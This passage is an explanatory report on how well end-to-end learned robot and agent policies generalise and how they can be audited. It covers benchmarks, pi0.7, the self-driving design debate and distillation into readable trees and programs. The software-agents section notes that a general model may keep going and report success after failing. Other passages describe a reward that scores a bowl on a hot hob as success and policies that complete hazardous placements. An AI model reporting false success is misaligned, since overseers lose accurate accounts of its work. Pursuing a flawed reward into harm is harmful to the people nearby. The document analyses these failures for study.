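# Generalisation and auditability in end-to-end learned robot and agent policies

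## What is an end-to-end learned policy, and what does it mean to audit one?

A policy is the rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. A simple thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on when the temperature is below 19 degrees. An end-to-end learned policy is a neural network that maps raw input, such as camera images and a typed instruction, directly to motor commands. Engineers train it as a whole and design no stages in between. An older modular system splits the work into parts such as perception, planning and control, which pass each other data that a person can read. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes a shift in the field from modular to end-to-end systems and attributes it to larger datasets, more realistic simulators and more computing power.

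Auditing a system means working out from the outside what it did, why it did it, and whether that was right. Auditability is how well people who did not build the system can do this.

### How a policy learns

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a robot policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the camera images at time t, the instruction in words and the state of the robot's joints. Aₜ is a short sequence of future movements, which roboticists call an action chunk. The vertical bar means "given", so the policy assigns probabilities to possible movements given the observation. The same scene can therefore produce somewhat different movements each time, which makes it harder for an investigator to reproduce an accident.

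Most robot policies learn first by copying people. An operator steers the arm through a task while a computer records each observation xᵢ together with the operator's action uᵢ. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the average mismatch between the policy's output and the operator's action:

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded pairs and ℓ measures the mismatch, for instance as the squared distance between two movements. Training a policy this way is called behaviour cloning. π0, a widely used robot policy, was trained on about 10,000 hours of such recordings. The recordings show what the operator did at each instant but not why, and the training objective does not depend on the operator's reasons.

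A well-known weakness of copying is that small errors carry the arm into positions the operators never visited, where the network's output gets worse and the errors grow. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAgger, in which the half-trained policy runs, an expert marks the right action for each situation it got into, and the policy is trained again with those pairs added to the data.

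The other route is trial and error, or reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward R, a score for each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total E[Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ, uₜ)], where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of reward matters, because a point for an empty table would count moving a bowl onto a hot hob as a success. In practice developers combine the two routes. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections together, and gives the policy a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. On its hardest tasks, including laundry folding and box assembly, it more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate.

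### One bowl, two systems

Suppose a kitchen robot is told to "clear the table". The last item is a plastic bowl, and the worktop is crowded. The robot puts the bowl on the glass hob, where someone finished cooking a few minutes earlier. The ring is still hot, and a red residual-heat warning lamp is lit in plain view of the robot's camera. The bowl melts, and a resident who grabs it burns a hand.

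Laboratory tests have found something similar. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated household tasks that need the same movement and differ only in whether the result is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They trained four robot policies on the safe tasks alone. As the policies got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, π0 completed 46% of the safe instructions and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Those instructions named the dangerous target, whereas "clear the table" lets the robot choose where to put things, so the figures don't measure how often a robot clearing a table would put a bowl somewhere dangerous. They do show that a policy can become skilled at a movement without learning much caution about where it ends.

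Suppose first that the kitchen robot is modular, with the same stages as the real system that *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes. One network estimates depth from a pair of images, which gives a 3D map of the scene. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, lists the objects and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal such as On(bowl, hob). A planner searches for a sequence of picks and places that reaches the goal without collisions, and a controller moves the joints along the resulting path.

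An investigator can open each of these in turn. The map has the hob in the right place, and the plan's steps (reach, grasp, carry, release) are sound. The object list records the hob as a free, flat surface but doesn't record that it is hot, so the error occurred before planning. Real systems make similar errors. In tests of *UniPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots, the most common cause of failure, at about 7.5% of cases, was a vision-language model that recognised the objects but got their states wrong. Those errors left the planner with no solution, whereas the one in this example lets it produce a plan that melts the bowl.

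Shen and colleagues traced every failure in 173 trials on their own robot in this way, each to a component that could be replaced. Of the 55 failures, 31 came from bad grasps, 13 from errors in the reconstructed shapes, 6 from the vision-language model and 5 from the planner.

Even so, reading the interfaces may not fully explain a failure. *NovaPlan* (2026), which describes another staged robot system, assigns a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot use. The list without heat would pass that check because the planner can use it, so the investigator has to compare the list with the actual kitchen. Even after tracing the omission to perception, the investigator may not know why the neural network that wrote the list left out the heat.

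Now suppose a single network runs the arm. π0.5-DROID, the end-to-end policy that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, takes images from two cameras plus the joint and gripper positions, and outputs fifteen successive sets of joint speeds, each with an open-or-close signal for the gripper. Most recent policies like this have three to seven billion weights, by Kadam and Parsa's count. The investigator therefore has the images, the instruction "clear the table", a file of several billion weights and the arm's movement. The lamp is visible in the images, but there is no line anywhere that identifies the hob or marks it as hot.

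The network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, may have contained no trace of the lamp. They may have contained one that the policy had not learned to use when deciding where to put bowls. Or the human demonstrators may often have put bowls on cold hobs, and the policy copied the habit. The arm moves the same way in all three cases, but each calls for a different repair.

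### Vision-language-action models and software agents

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a vision-language model trained on web images and text, and is then trained on robot recordings to output movements. The term dates from RT-2, which output robot movements as if they were words. The web training is meant to give the robot general knowledge it can use in physical tasks, so that it can follow an instruction about an object that no demonstrator handled. Some VLAs also produce a readable intermediate step. In the hierarchical designs that Kadam and Parsa survey, one network outputs an intermediate z, which may be a short sentence naming the next subtask, a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal, and a second network turns z into movement. If the recorded z were "put the bowl on the hob", an investigator could tell that the policy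 chose the hob before it generated the movement, but not why it chose the hob.

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that the term has no standard definition and describes the usual loop: at each step the model outputs either a tool call or a reply to the user, the tool's result goes into the model's context, and the next step depends on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, counts a system only if it can make changes on a computer and choose among tools. Because the agent's actions are text, if it deletes the wrong folder, an investigator with the record can read the exact command and everything in the context before it. However, it is as hard to establish why the network produced that command as why the arm went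 to the hob.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

How well a policy works in a kitchen depends partly on how closely that kitchen resembles its training data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition of out-of-distribution data, and they offer a workable one. They treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution P_train and the situations in use as draws from P_test. New data are out-of-distribution if P_test differs from P_train, and in-distribution otherwise. For example, night images are out-of-distribution for a drone whose vision model was trained on daytime photographs. The paper adds that a model can also fail on in-distribution input if the situation is rare and the training sample contained few examples of it.

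Generalisation, in this field, means success on what the training data did not contain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the modest version: its example is a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils and should manage blue ones without a new dataset. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort the possible changes into 22 types, according to whether they alter the image, the instruction, the required movement or some combination. For most purposes four broad kinds are enough:

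- new objects, such as a courgette in place of a carrot;
- new places, with other surfaces, clutter or lighting;
- new tasks, such as rotating a bottle where the demonstrations only picked it up;
- new robot bodies, with a different arm or gripper.

Their list also includes changes that alter the right movement but don't show in the image, such as a change in temperature. A hot glass hob with no lamp in view is one such case. No policy, modular or end-to-end, could tell it from a cold one using ordinary cameras alone, so an audit should conclude that the robot needed another sensor. The invented case is harder because the lamp is visible. Its few red pixels are the only difference between this kitchen and hundreds of harmless ones, so the scene looks familiar even though the right action has changed.

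### Five kinds of checking, and the people who need them

People use "checking an AI system" for at least five activities that answer different questions.

To verify a system, in the strict sense of formal verification, is to prove mathematically that it meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, a proof could show that a gripper can never release an object above a ring whose sensor reads more than 50 degrees. The proof covers only that property and that set of inputs. Usage varies, and the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guide to safety evidence for robots, also counts testing as verification.

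Testing means running the policy on chosen cases and counting the outcomes. For example, it can show how often the robot put something on a hot surface in 500 trial kitchens, which supports an estimate for similar kitchens. Monitoring happens during use, when a runtime monitor watches the policy and warns or stops the arm if a failure looks likely. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, sharply distinguishes monitoring from explanation, since a monitor can prevent a bad outcome without revealing why the policy was heading for it.

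Logging records what happened, in order, so that people can reconstruct it later. Even with a perfect log of every image and joint command, the resident would not know why the end-to-end robot acted as it did. Explaining the decision means identifying what actually produced it. A plausible explanation can still be false. "The robot mistook the hob for a tray" sounds reasonable, but so far no evidence supports it.

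Which of these a person needs depends on what they have to decide. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for transparent autonomous systems, lists five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) adds the engineer who debugs the network, and notes that engineers and legislators need a different kind of explanation than everyday users do. For the melted bowl, the list has five people.

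| Person | What they need to know | What mainly serves them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which change to the data, sensors or training would stop a repeat | An explanation, then tests of the repair |
| Operator, here whoever runs the robot | Whether to stop it now, and whether it can work unattended | A monitor, and test results from kitchens like this one |
| Investigator | What happened, in what order, and what caused it | A complete log and a faithful explanation |
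| Regulator | Whether robots of this model are safe enough to sell | Proofs where they exist, and test evidence |
| Injured person | Why it happened, and who answers for it | A plain account that their own expert can check against the log |

The regulator can do a lot without knowing why the robot put this bowl on this hob. The injured person needs that explanation and can't get it from an average over 500 kitchens.

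### The suspected trade-off

Researchers working on self-driving cars encountered this problem early. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that engineers can trace a malfunction in a modular system back to its original source. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) says it is hard to find where an end-to-end system's errors begin because the system lacks intermediate outputs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists debugging, verification and safety guarantees among the things that become harder in such systems.

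The 2020 survey also gives the argument for removing the interfaces. An interface passes on only the information its designers included. If the object list has no field for heat, the planner cannot take the lamp into account, even if the lamp is clearly visible in the camera image. A network trained from pixels to movement has no such restriction and could, with suitable examples, learn to keep bowls away from red lamps without anyone having listed lamps as relevant. Once somebody has thought of heat, adding it to a modular system may take little work. Shen and colleagues taught theirs to wipe a whiteboard in under a day by adding two symbolic terms, a planning step and a small controller. But a home contains many things that designers will not have thought to include.

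The suspicion, then, is that removing the interfaces makes the policy flexible but also removes what an auditor would have read. This claim needs testing, and either part could be wrong independently of the other. Removing the interfaces may add less flexibility than its advocates suppose, or engineers may be able to get much of that flexibility while keeping some readable steps. And even where the interfaces are gone for good, proofs, tests, monitors, logs and probes of the network's activations may give the five people in the table enough of what they need.

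## Do end-to-end policies generalise better than engineered systems?

A policy without hand-designed interfaces can use details that no designer listed, such as the lamp on the hob. End-to-end training also gives perception a more useful target. Engineers of a modular system usually train perception separately, for instance to minimise the average error in estimated depth, which gives a one-centimetre error on the wall behind a mug the same weight as one on its handle. End-to-end training scores only the final movement and passes the error back through every layer, so perception improves where its mistakes spoil the movement. A VLA also starts with whatever its vision-language model learned from the web. A modular system can use a pretrained model too, as Shen and colleagues' system does to list objects, but only the information its interface can carry reaches the arm.

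An end-to-end policy could learn what these arguments describe, but it could equally learn that the mug usually stands on the left. The outcome depends heavily on the training data.

### From π0.5 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that builds VLAs for many kinds of robot, has published some of the most detailed evidence in favour. In April 2025 it released π0.5, a model meant to do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. The model first writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", then outputs one second of joint movements in fifty steps. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the training data contained about 400 hours from the type of mobile robot used in the tests, plus recordings from other robots, many of them in other homes, and web material such as captioned images.

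The company trained versions of π0.5 that each lacked one source of data. It then told them to put named objects, some of kinds absent from the robot data, into a drawer. The full version succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% without web data, 49% without the older recordings from other types of robot, and 31% without the recordings from other homes. On ordinary cleaning tasks the web data made almost no difference (83% with it, 82% without), so it helped mainly when the objects were new. The company also varied the number of places in the training data, and with about 100, π0.5 performed almost as well as a version trained in the test home itself.

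These experiments compare end-to-end policies only with one another, so they show what broad data adds but not how an engineered system would have performed in the same kitchens.

π0.7 followed in April 2026 with a harder aim: tasks and robot bodies that the data did not cover. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about five billion weights that learns from good demonstrations, clumsy ones, failures and runs by the company's earlier policies. Copying all of that indiscriminately would produce an average of good and bad behaviour. Each example therefore carries labels for its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes, along with a written subtask and sometimes a picture of the scene a little later. At run time the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes, and a second model can draw the pictures. The team tested the labels by training laundry policies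 on larger and larger slices of data whose average quality fell as they grew. Policies without labels could get worse as data was added, while those with labels kept improving.

The most striking result is that π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which the company had collected no folding data. Most of its folding data came from a small, light two-arm robot, whose operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table. On the longer, heavier UR5e arms, the policy grasped from straight above. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, none of whom had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, made three attempts each and succeeded in 80.6% of trials. The policy, helped by generated images, succeeded in 80%. The operators had no warm-up on an awkward machine, so the policy matched skilled people's first attempts, which is a lower standard than skilled folding.

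Ai and colleagues report overall success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A rate of 60 to 80% is too low for unattended work in a kitchen, but a conventional controller written for the small robot would normally need reprogramming before it could fold anything on the UR5e.

Other developers reported similar advances later in 2026, but gave fewer figures. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model plans and a VLA moves a whole humanoid. A smaller version adapts to new two-arm robots, typically with fewer than 200 examples, which is a lesser achievement than folding a shirt with none. Google DeepMind (2026) lists tests of the smaller version on new scenes, instructions and movements, but Parada's announcement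 gives no success rates.

Commercial users still mostly rely on collecting more data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes the usual routine of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to collect next. One partner had a robot deburring parts after four days of this.

### What happens when the objects move

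End-to-end policies appear to generalise less well in tests that change one thing at a time. Many policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions, so a policy could pass by memorising one movement per scene. They altered the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Scores nearly collapsed when objects moved or tasks changed.

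The failures looked like replayed movements. When instructed to put the salad dressing in the basket, the arm picked up alphabet soup if testers had put it in the dressing's place. If they had removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty space where it usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters produced almost the same movement.

Later papers repeated the test with newer policies. The table gives success rates in per cent. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports the figures for π0.5 and for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before acting. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports those for PatchWAM, a policy that also models how the scene will change.

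| What the testers changed | π0.5 | PatchWAM | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 95.8 | 96.8 | 73.3 |
| Appearance of the objects | 96.0 | 80.8 | 60.2 |
| Positions of the objects | 20.8 | 8.8 | 57.5 |
| The task | 0.75 | 5.0 | 57.4 |

The high scores for reworded instructions could come from policies that understand the new wording or from policies whose movements don't depend on the instruction at all. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by changing the instructions given to a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. With an empty instruction, the VLA did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Moving objects and changing the task are therefore better tests, because a policy that repeats a stored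 movement fails them, though they can't reveal what inside the network produces that movement.

A collapse on these tests is still weak evidence that end-to-end policies can only memorise. Objects hardly move in LIBERO's demonstrations, so training doesn't penalise a policy for learning positions. Newer designs do better: *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0% on moved objects and changed tasks together, against 11.0% for π0.5. Comparisons need some care because, according to *RageVLA* (2026), the released code for LIBERO-PRO contains two position tests. One covers all 40 tasks and is used for the leaderboard, while the other shifts objects by graded distances in only ten tasks.

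The LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, covering camera angle, the arm's starting pose, lighting, background, image noise, layout and instruction wording. In 2025 Fei and colleagues saw success fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera or starting pose. They then retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under new camera angles rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success under new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

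A year later, *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did about as well without the varied demonstrations. Its policy, trained only on LIBERO, scored 96.75% there and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. It scored about 94% with new lighting or backgrounds, 65.7% with new camera angles and 60.8% with new starting poses. Policies now handle changes to a scene's appearance much better than changes to its geometry. An installer could limit the geometric changes by bolting the camera down and starting the arm from the same pose each time.

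The highest scores now come from a different arrangement, in which a general-purpose model steers the robot directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without changing its weights. For each task, the model first studied the available training material and wrote itself notes and, on many benchmarks, small Python programs. It then issued movements, checked the results and corrected itself. On LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task variants, it succeeded in 98.3% of 800 trials, compared with 50.0% for the best published policy without such an agent. Its notes came partly from practice on the same families of altered tasks, so they gave some indication of what would change, though they contained no coordinates or stored movements.

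This result is hard to classify as end-to-end or engineered, because GPT-6 Astra is a single trained network but its notes, programs and commands are text that an investigator can read. On RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, Cai and colleagues measured success rates of 6.9% for π0.5 and 15.6% for GPT-6 Astra when each worked alone. Success rose to 25.8% when GPT-6 Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements before the arm made them, and to 54.2% when it had also studied demonstrations beforehand.

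GPT-6 Astra's drawback is speed. Even on tasks it almost always completes, it needed nearly an hour per attempt, in a simulator that pauses while the model computes. On real robots, without demonstrations, it picked and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

### Where did the air-fryer skill come from?

Physical Intelligence's announcement of its π0.7 model, *π0.7* (2026), describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of a robot cooking with one. Given only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps with commands such as "open the air fryer". The company then used these coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that issues the commands itself, and the robot did the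 task on its own, without anyone having steered its arms through it.

The developers had to search their own training data to find out where the robot had learned what an air fryer is. After a long search they found two episodes, recorded in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer. They also found clips in DROID, an open dataset that other researchers had recorded with a different arm. The company judged these clips quite different from what its mobile robot did, and concluded that the policy had combined pieces of several skills.

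A journalist who looked at the same material was less impressed. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* pointed out that in the DROID footage the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The supposedly new task was close to this, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't say definitively which tasks are unseen, because their dataset is so large that related skills may appear in it under another label or as an incidental part of another job. They argue that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining known pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same either way.

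Both sides accept what the clips show but disagree about how similar two tasks must be before the second no longer counts as new. Neither side has shown that the clips caused the behaviour, because finding a similar episode does not show that the policy would fail without it. The direct test would be to remove the clips, retrain the policy and see whether the robot can still do the task.

Ai and colleagues ran a coarser version of that test. Removing the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks substantially reduced success on new tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. Task variety evidently matters, but the experiment cannot show the effect of any single episode.

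Tracing a skill to its source gets harder as training data gets broader. When Shen and colleagues' modular robot wipes a whiteboard, the skill comes from the symbolic terms and the controller that someone added for it. The air-fryer skill could have come from web images, videos of people, other robots' recordings, runs by earlier policies or the model that draws the goal pictures, and probably came from several of these. The melted bowl raises the same problem, because the policy's developer could search for demonstrations of bowls on hobs, find some, and still not know whether they led to the accident. An outside auditor also cannot rely on a statement that a robot was never trained to do something, because the people who hold the data cannot be sure of it themselves.

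### The dispute in self-driving

Carmakers and their suppliers have argued over the same choice for a decade. In 2016 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples to reach a given accuracy than training meaningful parts separately. They were concerned with driving, where errors must be extremely rare.

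Such a gap can arise because the number of possible scenes grows much faster than the number of features. Suppose the right manoeuvre depends on ten features of a scene, each with two possible states. With labelled features, engineers can train ten recognisers on 20 kinds of example, two for each feature, and write the combining rule by hand. A learner that sees only whole scenes and final manoeuvres, and finds no structure they share, faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each further feature doubles that number. The weakest assumption in this argument is that the learner finds no shared structure. Pretraining supplies much of that structure in advance, and developers can add labels for objects and lanes when training an end-to-end network. The 2016 result shows that the gap can occur, but not how large it is on real roads.

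Tesla has gone furthest towards end-to-end driving. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers widely in 2024, described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, defended the design in October 2025 by arguing that people can easily judge whether to drive through a large puddle or go round it through an empty oncoming lane, but that programmers struggle to write rules for that judgement. *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), from the British company Wayve, argues that a learned driving system can move to new cities by adding data, whereas a conventional system needs detailed maps and new rules.

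Mobileye still defends a system of several parts. In 2024 it argued that an end-to-end learner copies what drivers commonly do, including faults such as rolling through stop signs. Engineers then have to correct these faults by choosing the training data, so their judgements end up in the dataset, where they are harder to see than in code.

Waymo and Nvidia both want the flexibility of end-to-end training but do not rely on it alone for safety. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo described a model trained end to end that also outputs objects and road layout in a structured form, which the company uses to check driving plans before the car carries them out. Nvidia's design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, presented in January 2026, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. Outsiders cannot easily judge which design generalises best, because the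 companies use different sensors, drive in different places and publish different measures.

### Software agents

In office software the change has gone further. A traditional automation script finds each button or field by its position or its name in the page's code, so a redesigned page can break it. An agent built on a general language model reads the page and finds the renamed field, so one model can do work that used to need a separate script for each website. The same model can also fix a program or query a database. This flexibility brings a new kind of failure. A broken script usually stops with an error, whereas a general model may carry on and report success. Cai and colleagues saw this on robots, where GPT-6 Astra mistook a mug that overlapped its peg in the camera image for one hanging from it, and the mug ended up on the table.

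## Does a policy that people can read have to perform worse?

The performance lost by making a policy readable is easiest to measure on small tasks, where researchers can build both an opaque policy and a readable one and compare their scores. A policy is readable by construction if a person can follow the policy itself, without a second tool to explain it. Such policies are usually decision trees, short programs, linear rules or very small neural networks.

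A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each final branch, or leaf, gives an action. In a tree for the kitchen robot, one question might be whether the nearest free surface is a hob and, if so, the next might be whether the ring is above 50 degrees. After the accident, an investigator could follow the answers down to the leaf and find where the decision went wrong.

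### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so researchers often train a neural network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree, a process called distillation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used distillation method. VIPER extends DAgger, in which an expert corrects a half-trained policy, and uses the neural network as the expert, or teacher.

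1. The teacher performs the task several times, and VIPER records every state together with the teacher's action.
2. VIPER gives each state a weight according to how much a mistake there would cost, and draws a new sample of the records in which heavily weighted states appear more often.
3. A standard tree-fitting algorithm called CART builds a tree that predicts the teacher's action from the state.
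4. The new tree performs the task. VIPER records the states it gets into, adds the teacher's action for each one, and returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), VIPER keeps the best tree.

The weight of a state s is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward the teacher collects on average from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the teacher takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the average reward lost by taking the worst possible action in s. In Pong it is small while the ball is far away and large just before the ball reaches the paddle. Bastani and colleagues show why simple agreement with the teacher is a poor target by constructing a task in which a copy that matches the teacher at every step except one earns nothing, while a copy that differs at every step except one earns almost the maximum.

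The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to win every point at Pong, whereas DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. A tree with one question and two answers could balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

A small tree is also easy to repair. A 31-node tree played a simplified Pong perfectly in 50 trial games, but an automatic solver found a starting position near the screen's edge from which the paddle could miss. The original network did not have this fault, so copying the network into a tree had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one question at the top of the tree. When they ran the solver again, it found no further failures.

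Nobody could work through a tree with 9,757 nodes by eye. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace which rules in a deep VIPER tree led to an action, but can't work through the whole tree unaided. Even one path may mislead a reader, because *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that tree paths can contain arbitrarily many conditions that don't affect the result. Distillation also produces a poor copy if no tree approximates the teacher well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes, and more rounds can't fix that.

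### Searching for a program

A program can be more compact than a tree because it can repeat steps and store values. Designers first define a small language, which fixes what the program can observe and which operations it can combine. An algorithm then searches for a good program in that language.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such search, NDPS, works in the car-racing simulator TORCS. A trained neural driver supplies examples of sensor readings and actions. The search generates many program outlines from the language, tunes the numbers in each so that its actions match the neural driver's, and picks the one that drives best. It then tries small changes to that program, scoring each on how closely it matches the neural driver and how well it drives.

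One program in this language aims for an engine speed of 0.44, in the simulator's units, when the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. It corrects towards that speed by adding 3.97 times the current error, 0.01 times the accumulated error and 48.79 times the latest change. An engineer would recognise this as a standard type of controller with two settings. The numbers came from the search, and the program includes no reasons for them.

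Language models have made the search much broader. FunSearch, which Rajabpour and colleagues also used, has a language model write candidate programs in ordinary Python, scores them on the task and has the model improve the best ones. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes several systems in which a model writes the robot's policy directly as code. One of them turns the code into a behaviour tree, a chart of steps and fallbacks that robot engineers already use.

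### Measuring readability

Studies that ask people which policy is more readable are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used two substitutes in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the work of tracing a single decision by hand, and the size of the policy's code in bytes stands for the work of reading all of it. A large tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because each decision uses only one path through the tree.

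A library call can hide thousands of multiplications in one line of code, so the team first "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python with each step of arithmetic written out. Without unfolding, policies of the same type but very different sizes got nearly the same readability score.

Their example is a linear rule for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v, the rule computes a score for each action and takes the highest:

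- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, the rule's scores for a car rolling left at v = −0.03 are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. For a car rolling right at v = 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. A reader with a calculator can work out that the rule mostly pushes the car the way it is already rolling.

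Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies: linear rules, ordinary decision trees, decision trees that combine several inputs in a single test, and small neural networks. More readable policies did not always perform worse, and sometimes they performed better. No type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree did best at Pong, while no readable policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game.

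On average, the copies usually matched their teachers on simple control tasks but fell well short on simulated robots and Atari games. These averages include the smallest versions of each type, which would be expected to do poorly. A bigger reservation is that the two measures track effort rather than understanding. A person could carry out every multiplication in a small neural network and get the right action without being able to say why the network produced it.

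### Small trees on walking robots

A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Polenciuc, 2025), found that readable policies lost much more performance. Polenciuc trained decision trees on nine sets of recordings from three simulated walking, hopping and running robots, and compared them with a combination of 1,000 trees. That combination is too large for anyone to follow, and it averaged 76.8 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The table gives the average scores of the readable versions.

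| Size limit | One tree for the whole robot | A separate tree for each joint |
|---|---|---|
| Small: 8 leaves or 3 levels of questions | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Medium: 32 leaves or 5 levels | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Large: 1,024 leaves and 20 levels | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| Up to 30 levels, any number of leaves | 63.6 | not tested |

Polenciuc thinks a person can audit trees of the first two sizes, but these reached at most 14% of the benchmark's score. The largest trees came fairly close to the benchmark, and on one set of hopping data a single tree beat it by 79.9 to 66.0, but these trees were too deep for people to check.

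One reason is that the task suits linear rules better than trees. Each leaf in these trees holds a fixed set of joint commands, so a tree needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response to a changing angle, whereas a linear rule can express it in one line. The training method probably widened the gap. The trees learned from fixed recordings, with no teacher to correct them in the states they reached themselves. CART also chooses its questions one at a time rather than searching for the best whole tree, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that even VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Better fitting might narrow the gap, but the half-cheetah tree with 9,757 nodes suggests that it won't close the gap on tasks like these.

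Polenciuc also found that a readable structure doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour. Each tree received both the state and a target for how much reward it should still collect. In one case, raising the initial target from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the score from 58.6 to 113.5. The same robot position can therefore lead to different movements, and an auditor has to reconstruct the rewards up to that moment to explain a particular movement.

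### Nineteen neurons and a camera

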